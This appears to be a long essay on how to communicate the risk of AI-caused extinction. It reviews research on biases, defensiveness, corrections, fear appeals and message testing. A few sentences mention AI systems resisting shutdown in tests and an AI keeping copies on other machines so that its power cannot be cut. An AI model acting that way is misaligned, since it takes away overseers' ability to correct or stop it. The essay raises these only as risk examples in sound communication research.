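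People are also too sure of their answers. When researchers asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answers to factual questions, 42.6% of the right answers fell outside the ranges, instead of 2%. An expert who calls a catastrophe impossible may be making the same mistake.

Yudkowsky noted that there were not yet any experiments on the psychology of existential risk. He therefore extrapolated from studies of how people think about other things, such as birds, floods and quiz questions. The biases found in those studies may lead people to neglect extinction, but people may also have other reasons for neglecting it.

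### The same errors on the other side

Nearly every bias in the catalogue can also explain why somebody worries too much. In the table below, the middle column follows Yudkowsky's argument, and the last column shows how a sceptic could answer it.

| Bias | Why people may worry too little | Why people may worry too much |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by what comes to mind | Nobody remembers an extinction | Everybody remembers films about killer machines |
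| Finding detailed stories likely | A reassurance with five safeguards sounds solid, even if all five have to work | A detailed account of the end of the world sounds likely |
| Judging risk by general feeling | People who like a technology see little danger in it | People who dislike AI companies see little else |
| Looking harder for flaws in unwelcome claims | Sceptics check only the warnings | Campaigners check only the reassurances |
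| Overconfidence | Some experts call disaster impossible | Some experts call it nearly certain |

Yudkowsky makes part of the sceptic's case too, complaining that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries.

Yudkowsky also warns in the chapter that learning about biases can make people worse at changing their minds, because it gives them a new way to dismiss any argument they dislike. He cites experiments in which the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Students with strong opinions rated the arguments they agreed with more highly and put more effort into attacking the others. Reading both sides pushed them further apart, and the politically knowledgeable students were more prone to these errors.

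The students' views may have moved further apart partly because they were shown both sides. *When the Shot Backfires* points out that this design makes it easy for people to pick out the side they agree with. Someone who reads only a warning about extinction can't do that, but can still dismiss its author as biased.

### Why people don't see their own bias

A person accused of bias will usually look for it and honestly report finding none. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed eight biases. The students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Students in a second class rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85.

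Vanity can't fully explain this, because the second class did not claim to be any better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, stage fright or unrealistic plans. People notice when they have put off an essay, but not when a bias affects their judgment. Pronin (2006) traces the blind spot to people's trust in introspection and their conviction that they see the world as it is.

Telling people about the bias didn't help much. In another experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves as better than the average Stanford student. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and had to say how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% thought it would rate them less favourably, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

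Many of those who stood by their ratings may have been right. If the 91 students were typical, about 45 really were better than average. That leaves at least 34 who had overrated themselves, and at most 19 of them admitted it. Even a common bias doesn't affect everyone, so a speaker who attributes it to one listener may be wrong about that person.

The original samples were small, but larger ones in Hong Kong and the United States supported the main claim. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* reports that the gap between how people rated themselves and others was 0.43 SD larger for biases than for ordinary shortcomings. Scientific training doesn't remove the blind spot. In *Biases in ecological research*, scientists thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's in the same field, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists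 as among beginners. The experts a campaigner most wants to convince may therefore be among the least likely to accept that they are biased, and the same may be true of senior campaigners.

### How an accusation changes a disagreement

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, studied what happens once people think an opponent is biased. In their first experiment, as described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's views on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, and how extreme her position was made no significant difference.

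Participants then imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. A psychological profile described the senator as either prone to bias or fairly objective. Nearly everyone preferred to cooperate, but those who read that the senator was prone to bias were more willing to attack the senator's credibility and less willing to listen. In another experiment, participants saw an opponent who behaved competitively as more biased than one who cooperated, and were more inclined to respond aggressively.

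Kennedy and Pronin call this a spiral. Disagreement makes the other person look biased, which seems to justify an attack, and the attack makes the attacker look biased too. Even a campaigner who never voices the belief that someone is biased can harm a discussion, because the belief gives them less reason to explain anything. The experiments show each step separately but don't measure how often real arguments go through all of them. Reading a profile of an imaginary senator is also very different from arguing with a colleague.

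### Pressure and threats to self-image

An accusation may also provoke reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the idea in 1966, thought that people who feel pushed want to restore their freedom, if necessary by doing the opposite of what they are told. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen developed the usual measure of reactance in 2005. They had people read messages about flossing and drinking, some full of commands, then rate their irritation and anger and write down their thoughts. They measured reactance by combining the anger with the objections people wrote down.

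Telling people "You must support a pause in AI development" clearly pressures them. Telling them "You are biased" demands nothing, but it implies that their own judgement shouldn't count. Some people also react more strongly than others. *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* reports some evidence that people high in reactance are less willing to act against bias after hearing about their own.

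The threat to a listener's self-image may matter more. In *Defensiveness Against Intergroup Biases Across Adulthood* (Beatty and Hill, 2023), 303 white American adults reported being more defensive about criticism of their biases towards other groups than about criticism of other aspects of themselves. *Overcoming the threat of anti-bias interventions* suggests that people find evidence of their own unfairness threatening because they want to think of themselves as moral. Being bad with large numbers is much less shameful than being prejudiced, so an accusation of scope neglect should hurt less. But some listeners will hear it as "you don't care whether everyone dies", which is a moral charge.

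*The cost of attributing moral blame* compared messages about factory farming that blamed readers for animal suffering with messages that absolved them. Blamed readers tended to believe more strongly in human superiority and to see less moral value in avoiding meat. Through these two defences, blame made attitudes to vegetarianism and veganism less favourable by an estimated 0.12 and 0.47 points. The estimates come from a mediation analysis, so they can't prove that defensiveness caused the change. The same reaction might explain why a numbered argument for charity that sounded like a scolding raised no money.

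If threat is the problem, reassuring people about themselves first might help. In a self-affirmation exercise, people write about a value that matters to them and is unrelated to the dispute. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that people who had done a similar exercise were more open to evidence against their views on the death penalty. But in 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by several research teams, which consistently found that such exercises had little effect on political opinions or factual beliefs.

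### Corrections rarely backfire

Because of reactance and threat, one might expect that correcting people strengthens their belief in the error. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to have found this "backfire effect". Their participants read a news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and some also read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't.

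The result became famous but has not held up as a general rule. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, also conclude that backfiring is uncommon. They do see some risk in repeating a false claim without clearly marking it as false, because people may later remember the claim and forget the denial.

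A speaker needn't be afraid to correct a factual mistake, but the correction may achieve less than hoped. Lee and Albarracín note that false information can go on influencing people's attitudes and intentions after they have stopped believing it. They also cite an average correlation of only 0.17 between what people believe and what they do, so beliefs account for about 3% of the variation in behaviour. The link is stronger for beliefs about the results of something, such as a vaccine's side effects (r = 0.30), than for beliefs that something exists (r = 0.12).

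Lee and Albarracín attribute the difference to the number of steps between belief and action. Someone who thinks a vaccine is harmful has an obvious reason to refuse it, but someone who has just accepted that AI could cause extinction must still decide that a law would reduce the danger, that legislators might pass one and that a letter would help. This may be another reason so few voters who fear extinction rank AI among their main issues.

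A correction also works better if it replaces the error with an explanation. For example, a correction to the belief that engineers can always cut an AI's power could explain that the AI might have copies on other machines, instead of just calling the belief a myth. But most experiments on corrections concern facts that somebody can check. Nobody can look up the probability of extinction, so telling people that their estimate is wrong is different and harder.

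### Warnings, training and questions

Warning people about a bias often does nothing. Yudkowsky's draft describes an experiment based on a lawsuit over a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of the participants who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 24% thought it should have taken precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, as did 56% of a third group who knew about the flood but were told not to let hindsight influence them. *I AM Being Fair* reports that people who were told how liking someone biases their judgement, and were asked to correct for it, failed to do so.

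Practice works better. People who got feedback on their overconfident ranges and a long explanation of the problem reduced their misses from 34% to 19%, though that is still far from 2%. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* reports on business students who had volunteered to play a computer game that teaches people to recognise several biases. On average 18 days later, they worked on a business case with a tempting but inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. They chose it 29% less often than students who did the case before the training.

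Even a short article can help people avoid a thinking error if it explains how. In one experiment, 297 people recruited online read an article either about the tendency to blame people's character for what their circumstances made them do, or about an unrelated subject. The first article reduced such errors by about 30% on average, but it had a clear effect only on people with a fairly small blind spot about their own biases.

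Debiasing might leave a reader who became better at weighing evidence either more or less worried about extinction. A campaigner who would accept only more worry is using the training as propaganda. Debiasing also takes more time than a person reading a leaflet has, though a student on a course may have enough.

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students conflicting studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. Students were less biased when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking them to be as objective as possible did not help. A speaker could ask a sceptic whether an equally speculative argument that AI is safe would seem just as weak, and should be ready to answer the reverse question.

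Asking people to explain why a claim might be true can make their belief in it harder to correct. Lee and Albarracín describe experiments in which people read invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make good firefighters. Many still believed this after learning that the cases were made up, especially those who had first had to explain why it might be true. So asking a sceptic to explain at length why AI can't be dangerous could strengthen that belief just before the speaker tries to change it.

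### Admitting errors and choosing words

Speakers can use their own mistakes as examples. Yudkowsky writes that he once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and says the statement now seems "like complete gibberish". This admission makes it harder to read the catalogue as a list of other people's failings. The drawback is that readers also learn he has been badly overconfident about AI.

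People also expect wording to affect how defensive a listener becomes. In *I understand you feel that way, but I feel this way*, 253 people read descriptions of conflicts and rated how likely various opening remarks were to make the other person defensive. They expected less defensiveness from remarks beginning with "I" than from those beginning with "you", and the least from remarks that acknowledged both people's perspectives. But the participants were predicting someone else's reaction, and the study didn't test the remarks in real conflicts.

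In a 2020 study of real disagreements, Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues identified wording that shows a willingness to engage with the other side, such as hedging a claim, acknowledging the other person's point and mentioning areas of agreement. Wikipedia editors who wrote this way received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. People also rated messages written this way as more persuasive, though such ratings don't reliably show whether a message changes anybody's mind. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* reports that people were less defensive about criticism from another group when the critics explained that they meant well. Defensiveness was measured by how fair people thought the criticism was.

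### Listening doesn't add persuasion, but stories do

All this advice assumes that people who feel less defensive are easier to persuade. Experiments with canvassers, who talk to voters at their doors or by video, have tested this assumption.

In "deep canvassing", the canvasser asks for the voter's opinion, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. In 2020 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three experiments with 6,869 voters, on prejudice against unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In the first, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. The same conversations with an exchange of stories reduced prejudice by 0.08 SD, and the effect lasted at least four months. The effect is small, but lasting effects from one conversation are unusual. The experiment couldn't show whether the stories or the respectful listening caused the change, because voters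 got both.

In *Listen for a change* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), professional canvassers spoke by video for about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. To separate the effect of storytelling from that of listening, the researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgemental listening. They measured opinions straight afterwards and again five weeks later.

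The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the conversation more carefully. According to Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*, it also made them less defensive. But the story worked just as well without good listening.

This is strong evidence that reducing defensiveness doesn't by itself persuade people. The experiment compared conversations with and without good listening, and no canvasser accused anyone of bias, so it doesn't show that insults are harmless. Listening might also have more effect over several conversations, or when the listener is willing to change. *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides* (2025) reports some attitude change among people who took a listening course together, though its design gives only what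 it calls "semi-causal" evidence.

The canvassers' stories introduced voters to a person from a group the voters distrusted, which a story about extinction can't do. A speaker could still tell the true story of how an engineer or a parent came to worry about AI, without pressuring anyone to agree.

### One sentence, rewritten twice

Suppose a speaker wants to raise the problem of scope neglect and begins like this.

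> You aren't worried about human extinction because your mind can't cope with large numbers.

A speaker who tells people that they are thinking wrongly claims to know what is going on in their heads, and they will not recognize the thinking described. A speaker who once made the same mistake could say so instead.

> I used to think of extinction as one more very large disaster. Then I noticed I had never asked what would be different if nobody survived.

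This version says "I" instead of "you" because people who rated opening remarks expected "I" to cause less defensiveness. Based on Kennedy and Pronin's experiments, it also omits the diagnosis, so the listener has no attack to return. But it leaves the listener to work out the conclusion, and messages that state their conclusions tend to be more persuasive. The speaker should probably add that preventing extinction deserves more effort than it gets.

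The other version leaves everybody's psychology out of it.

> A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million to rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody. How much more would you do to prevent extinction?

This gives a neglectful listener the comparison they missed, which fits the finding that corrections need to replace the error with something. The question leaves the decision to the listener, which should produce less reactance than a command. It also prompts them to compare the two cases, which people often fail to do unaided, as in the physics experiment with the falling ball. Each finding comes from research on another subject, so the rewritten sentences are reasonable guesses that campaigners should test.

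### When to be blunt

A speaker who hedges every claim and praises every objection may leave the audience unsure whether there is anything to worry about. If an official says that no AI system has ever resisted a shutdown in a test, and a published test shows otherwise, it is useful to say that the statement is false and then give the evidence. Corrections rarely backfire, so fear of backfiring is a poor reason to be vague.

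The speaker may also need to persuade someone other than the person being corrected. In a public debate, the audience needs to learn which claim is wrong, and a gentle exchange of perspectives may obscure that. Some people have also asked for criticism, such as forecasters who circulate a draft to find its mistakes. In all these cases, the speaker can criticize the claim bluntly without commenting on how the person who made it thinks.

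### When bias is beside the point

Anyone who explains a disagreement by the other side's bias is assuming that the other side is wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to show. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, called this mistake Bulverism, after an imaginary man who learned as a boy that you don't need to refute an opponent if you can explain how he came to be so silly. Yudkowsky makes the same objection and advises critics to begin with an opponent's factual errors: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" For example, anyone who wants to know how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth has to study astronomy rather than the psychology of the people who disagree about it.

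Some people who ignore extinction have no trouble with large numbers. Take someone who puts its probability at one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

Someone who thinks the chance of human extinction is one in a million can sensibly worry more about road accidents, which kill more than a million people every year, unless they also count the generations who would never be born. The disagreement with this person is about the probability, and research on scope neglect, such as the study of what people would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds, can't settle it. People may also be unconcerned because they lack information. Field found that the least concerned AI experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

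Psychology does become relevant when somebody offers other people's judgement as evidence, as in the common argument that if AI were really so dangerous, more people would be doing something about it. Yudkowsky answers with Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments, in which smoke entered a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. With three unsuspecting people in the room, somebody reported it in 38% of cases. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it. People look to each other to find out whether there is an emergency, while trying to look calm themselves. The public's calm is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe, though anyone who thinks it is dangerous still has to say why.

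## Fear, hope and the choice of which harm to name

According to the best-known theory of frightening messages, whether readers act on a danger or stop thinking about it depends largely on whether they have an obvious step to take. Someone who sees smoke coming under a door can leave the room and report it, but someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone has no such obvious step.

### Two judgements about a threat

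The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied it to environmental and technological hazards. A fear appeal describes a severe and likely danger to get people to follow a recommendation. In the model, people respond to a fear appeal by making two judgements.

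1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they pay no further attention.
2. If the threat seems serious, they judge their power to act, which Witte calls efficacy. This includes whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

When people see a serious threat and a remedy they can use, they try to control the danger, for example by putting on sunscreen. If they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them, which is a form of reactance.

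The model also predicts when extra fear stops helping. As long as people's sense of efficacy exceeds their sense of threat, a more frightening message makes them more likely to act. They start to give up at what Witte calls the critical point, when the threat seems larger than their power to deal with it. People who think nothing can be done reach that point immediately.

A good remedy isn't enough if the threat doesn't feel real. In 1988 US authorities urged most households to test for radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people used it because they thought their own homes were safe. Many people also feel safe from human extinction, so a list of things they can do about it won't interest them. Others already believe in the danger and need a reason to think somebody can reduce it. Frightening this second group further may push them past the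 critical point.

After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public, and 43% wanted to know about accident prevention and the effects of radioactivity.

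The model fits political dangers less well than personal ones. Witte classes angry protests against a nearby reactor as a way of controlling fear. But an ordinary person acting alone can't make a reactor or an AI system safer, and a protest may be the most useful thing they can do.

### Does fear backfire?

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening health messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

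The largest meta-analysis of fear appeals supports using them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 SD on average. Messages with a statement about efficacy did better, but those without one still worked. Some individual experiments had negative results, but the meta-analysis found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired. It also found no support for the old idea that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones.

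Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at the two kinds of efficacy separately. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, they compared the effects of a frightening message on intentions and behaviour with those of a milder message or no message.

| What the frightening message said about the remedy | Comparisons | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
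| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| It doesn't work well | 17 | 0.23 |
| You can do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 104 | 0.31 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 0.09 |

Messages that said the remedy works had about twice the effect of messages that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry it out made no clear difference. Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy moved people in the recommended direction, which is hard to explain if such messages simply backfire. The rows come partly from different experiments on different subjects, so they don't isolate the effect of one sentence. Still, they suggest a campaigner should spend less space on how easy it is to write to a legislator and more on why the proposed law would work.

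The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) analysed the six experiments they found that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour by 0.31 SD when efficacy was high, and had no reliable effect when it was low. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. The only study in the review that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

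Even when a frightening message has a positive effect on average, some people may turn away from it. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals produced both useful action and defensive reactions such as avoidance. Defensive reactions were strongest when the message gave people little reason to believe they could do anything effective about the threat. Most experiments probably understate avoidance, because participants have agreed to read the message.

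It's also unclear how far these results apply to extinction. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection concerned health. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55 SD, compared with only 0.06 SD for those about the environment or society. Unlike quitting smoking, preventing climate change or an AI catastrophe takes more than one person. The 0.06 average comes from just 11 comparisons, but they cover the subjects most like existential risk.

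### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate researchers have found that a gloomy message can improve one outcome and worsen another. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues reported testing 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A text designed to arouse negative emotions about climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the amount of tedious work people did to get trees planted.

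Despair may explain the drop. But several other interventions also reduced the tree-planting work, and none increased it. People who have just spent time on one task may be less willing to start another.

Saffron O'Neill and colleagues found a similar split in 2013, when they showed pictures to people in Britain, the United States and Australia. Pictures of climate damage made people feel that the issue was more important but that they were less able to do anything about it. Pictures of future energy technology made them feel more able to act. One survey about the television film *The Day After* found the same split.

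A gloomy message may therefore work well for a campaign that wants people to pass on a warning, but it could be a poor choice for one that wants them to give up an evening to meet their representative.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, compared fear and hope in messages about AI. The experiment took place in 2023 or later, since it reused questions from polls held that year. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. Each article explained that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article then discussed only the risks, the hope article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

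| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of an existential catastrophe | The fear article raised it most, followed by the mixed and then the hope article |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it, with no significant differences between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | The fear and hope articles both raised it slightly |

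Among readers of the fear article, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited how much it raised perceived risk.

Readers of the hope article supported regulation most, but the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance. Johanna posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where an automatically generated summary concluded, without enough evidence, that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference smaller than about 0.23 SD.

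Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to explain the hope article's results on regulation. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. The hope article aroused less fear, but it apparently made up for this by making regulation seem more effective and by being more believable. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that it helps to say the remedy works. But the evidence for these explanations is only correlational.

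People who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause in AI development, perhaps because they thought the problem was already being handled well. Describing progress in AI safety may therefore weaken the case for a pause, though campaigners who want a new regulator can describe it without that risk.

The mixed article came closest to following Witte's advice to combine a threat with a remedy, but it didn't clearly do best on any of these outcomes. This is only weak evidence against the model, because there was just one article of each kind. A member of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that something other than emotion could have caused the differences. For instance, the hope article included information about safety work that the fear article left out. Johanna also advised caution, having tested many things without firm hypotheses.

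### What a packet of warnings changed

Hou and colleagues included frightening material in their 2026 experiment on human-like wording to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. In this part of the study, 97 people answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. One excerpt included the warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

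Readers' view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI systems safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Their views on how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm, and their overall view of whether AI will replace human workers, hardly changed. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether people could lose control of AI.

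The result for society's future is more trustworthy than the one for safety testing, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after, but different questions about testing. If the later testing questions led to more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The analysis can't rule this out because it compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and it also has the other weaknesses of before-and-after surveys.

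If the fall in confidence is real, it could hurt a campaign, because many proposals to reduce AI risk would require companies to test their systems before releasing them. Readers persuaded by a warning that such tests don't work would see little point in requiring them. A writer could avoid this by explaining what current tests miss and how better ones would find it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

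A speaker also has to choose which harm to describe. Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as spreading false information or treating job applicants unfairly. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they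 would differ mainly in subject.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's.

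| Question about immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How significant would their impact be? | 1–10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 came very close to significance, and on its own it would have supported the critics, but it didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger. Participants also still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

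This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make a person care less about present harms. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the result to support the broader claim that one worry about AI usually adds to another. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

But the critics' strongest worry is about institutions. A person can rate both kinds of harm eight out of ten, but a newspaper has only one front page and a research funder has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also can't show the effect of several years of news coverage, because participants saw only five headlines in one afternoon.

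The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something, and Hoes and Gilardi came to think that the answers mixed likelihood with impact. So the higher ratings don't necessarily mean that readers thought an existential catastrophe was more likely.

Participants also gave existential and immediate risks similar impact ratings, although the question asked how significant each would be if it happened. They may have overlooked how much larger the existential harms would be, or the ten-point scale may have left too little room to express the difference. Either way, just telling people that extinction would be very bad is unlikely to make it stand out from other harms.

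### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believe about AI, while Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* which messages would make people act. The researchers work for Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes.

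In a method called maximum difference scaling, each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen randomly from a set of 18. Participants picked the message that would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely. Each participant saw each message about three times (15 × 4/18). A score around zero means that participants picked a message as "most likely" about as often as "least likely". The method prevents people from calling every message important, which they can do when they rate messages one at a time.

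Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health would have scored about zero without one unpopular message.

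The test shows which messages people prefer, but not how much effect any of them has. The ranking could be the same whether every message persuaded 40% of readers to sign a petition or none persuaded anyone. The test also relies on people to predict their own behaviour, and AI Impacts' polls suggest that the texts people find compelling aren't always the ones that change their minds. To find out whether the extinction messages have any effect, the researchers would need a control group and a real petition.

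Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the score is low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They admit that they inferred these psychological explanations from work on other subjects. The first explanation is the most doubtful. It comes from terror management theory, which holds that people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world when something reminds them of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 248 studies, 89 of which used messages that mentioned death. They tested three of the theory's predictions about such messages and found support for none.

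The third explanation has more support, since people who wrote stories about a satellite attack affecting their own lives came to care more about satellite security. It would also help to explain why children scored so well. In a 1965 experiment included in the meta-analysis, a threat to the listener's family changed attitudes by 0.84 SD, while a threat to the nation had almost no effect. Each comparison had fewer than 30 people, so even a gap that large could be due to chance.

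Search data point the same way as the message test. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, even after well-known scientists and company leaders signed a statement about the risk. In August 2025 many news outlets covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" then rose sharply. But searches follow the news, and they don't show that anybody joined a campaign.

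Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, a result that deserves more attention than Trippenbach and colleagues give it. An engineered disease is far more concrete than "extinction" and much closer to an existential risk than unemployment is. Arguments about misuse also did comparatively well in AI Impacts' polls, so a speaker who wants to stay on the subject of catastrophe could start with these weapons. However, Trippenbach's team suspects that worries about world events temporarily raised the score, and the theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

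### Does support for one cause help the other?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should begin with harms to jobs, children and relationships. They argue that politicians won't resist the technology companies unless many voters care about AI, and that voters will start to care because of harms they already recognise. The laws that follow could also reduce existential risk. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors hired to check how a chatbot treats teenagers could later check whether an AI system resists being shut down.

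They compare this with environmental politics, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy supply grew into a lasting movement. They call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction, and a sceptic could easily pick a less successful example.

The main objection is that people who want a particular harm stopped may settle for a law that stops only that harm. A parent who worries about chatbots may be content with an age limit. Someone who fears unemployment may want retraining, higher benefits or a ban on AI in their own profession, and none of these would prevent a company from building a system it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could stall at such measures, or that opponents could dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

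Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So job loss, the theme that scored highest in the survey, may produce less political pressure than its score suggests.

Whether support carries over probably depends on the policy. Slower AI development would give both workers and safety researchers more time, so people with either worry could support it. A limit on the most powerful systems would be harder to defend to someone who joined the campaign to protect a customer service job, since a much weaker system could do that job. Before choosing a message, a campaigner can check whether the law that would satisfy the new supporters would also reduce the risk of extinction.

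The existing experiments don't settle the dispute. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read about immediate harms, but their analysis concentrates on whether talk of extinction reduces concern about those harms. Campaigners who start with jobs need to know whether talk of immediate harms affects concern about extinction. Kestin and Soares noted in 2026 that comparatively little research had yet been done on how audiences respond to arguments about existential risk.

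Researchers could test this directly by giving one group a message about jobs, another a message about extinction and a third an unrelated text. They would then ask all three groups whether they supported a law aimed only at preventing extinction, such as one requiring developers to prove, before training a very powerful system, that people could shut it down. If readers of the jobs message supported this law no more than the control group did, campaigners would have to make the case for the law separately.

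## Neutral presentation and what it achieves

In Johanna's experiment, the article that discussed only the risks of AI raised perceived risk the most, but readers found it less credible than the others. A speaker who wants people to believe the warning might therefore try to be neutral, appealing to neither fear nor hope. But "neutral" has three different meanings, and a text can be neutral in any one sense without being neutral in the others.

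Calm wording avoids language meant to stir up feelings. Balanced content gives the considerations for and against a conclusion in proportion to the evidence. A writer who aims to inform leaves the decision to readers, without trying to persuade them of one answer.

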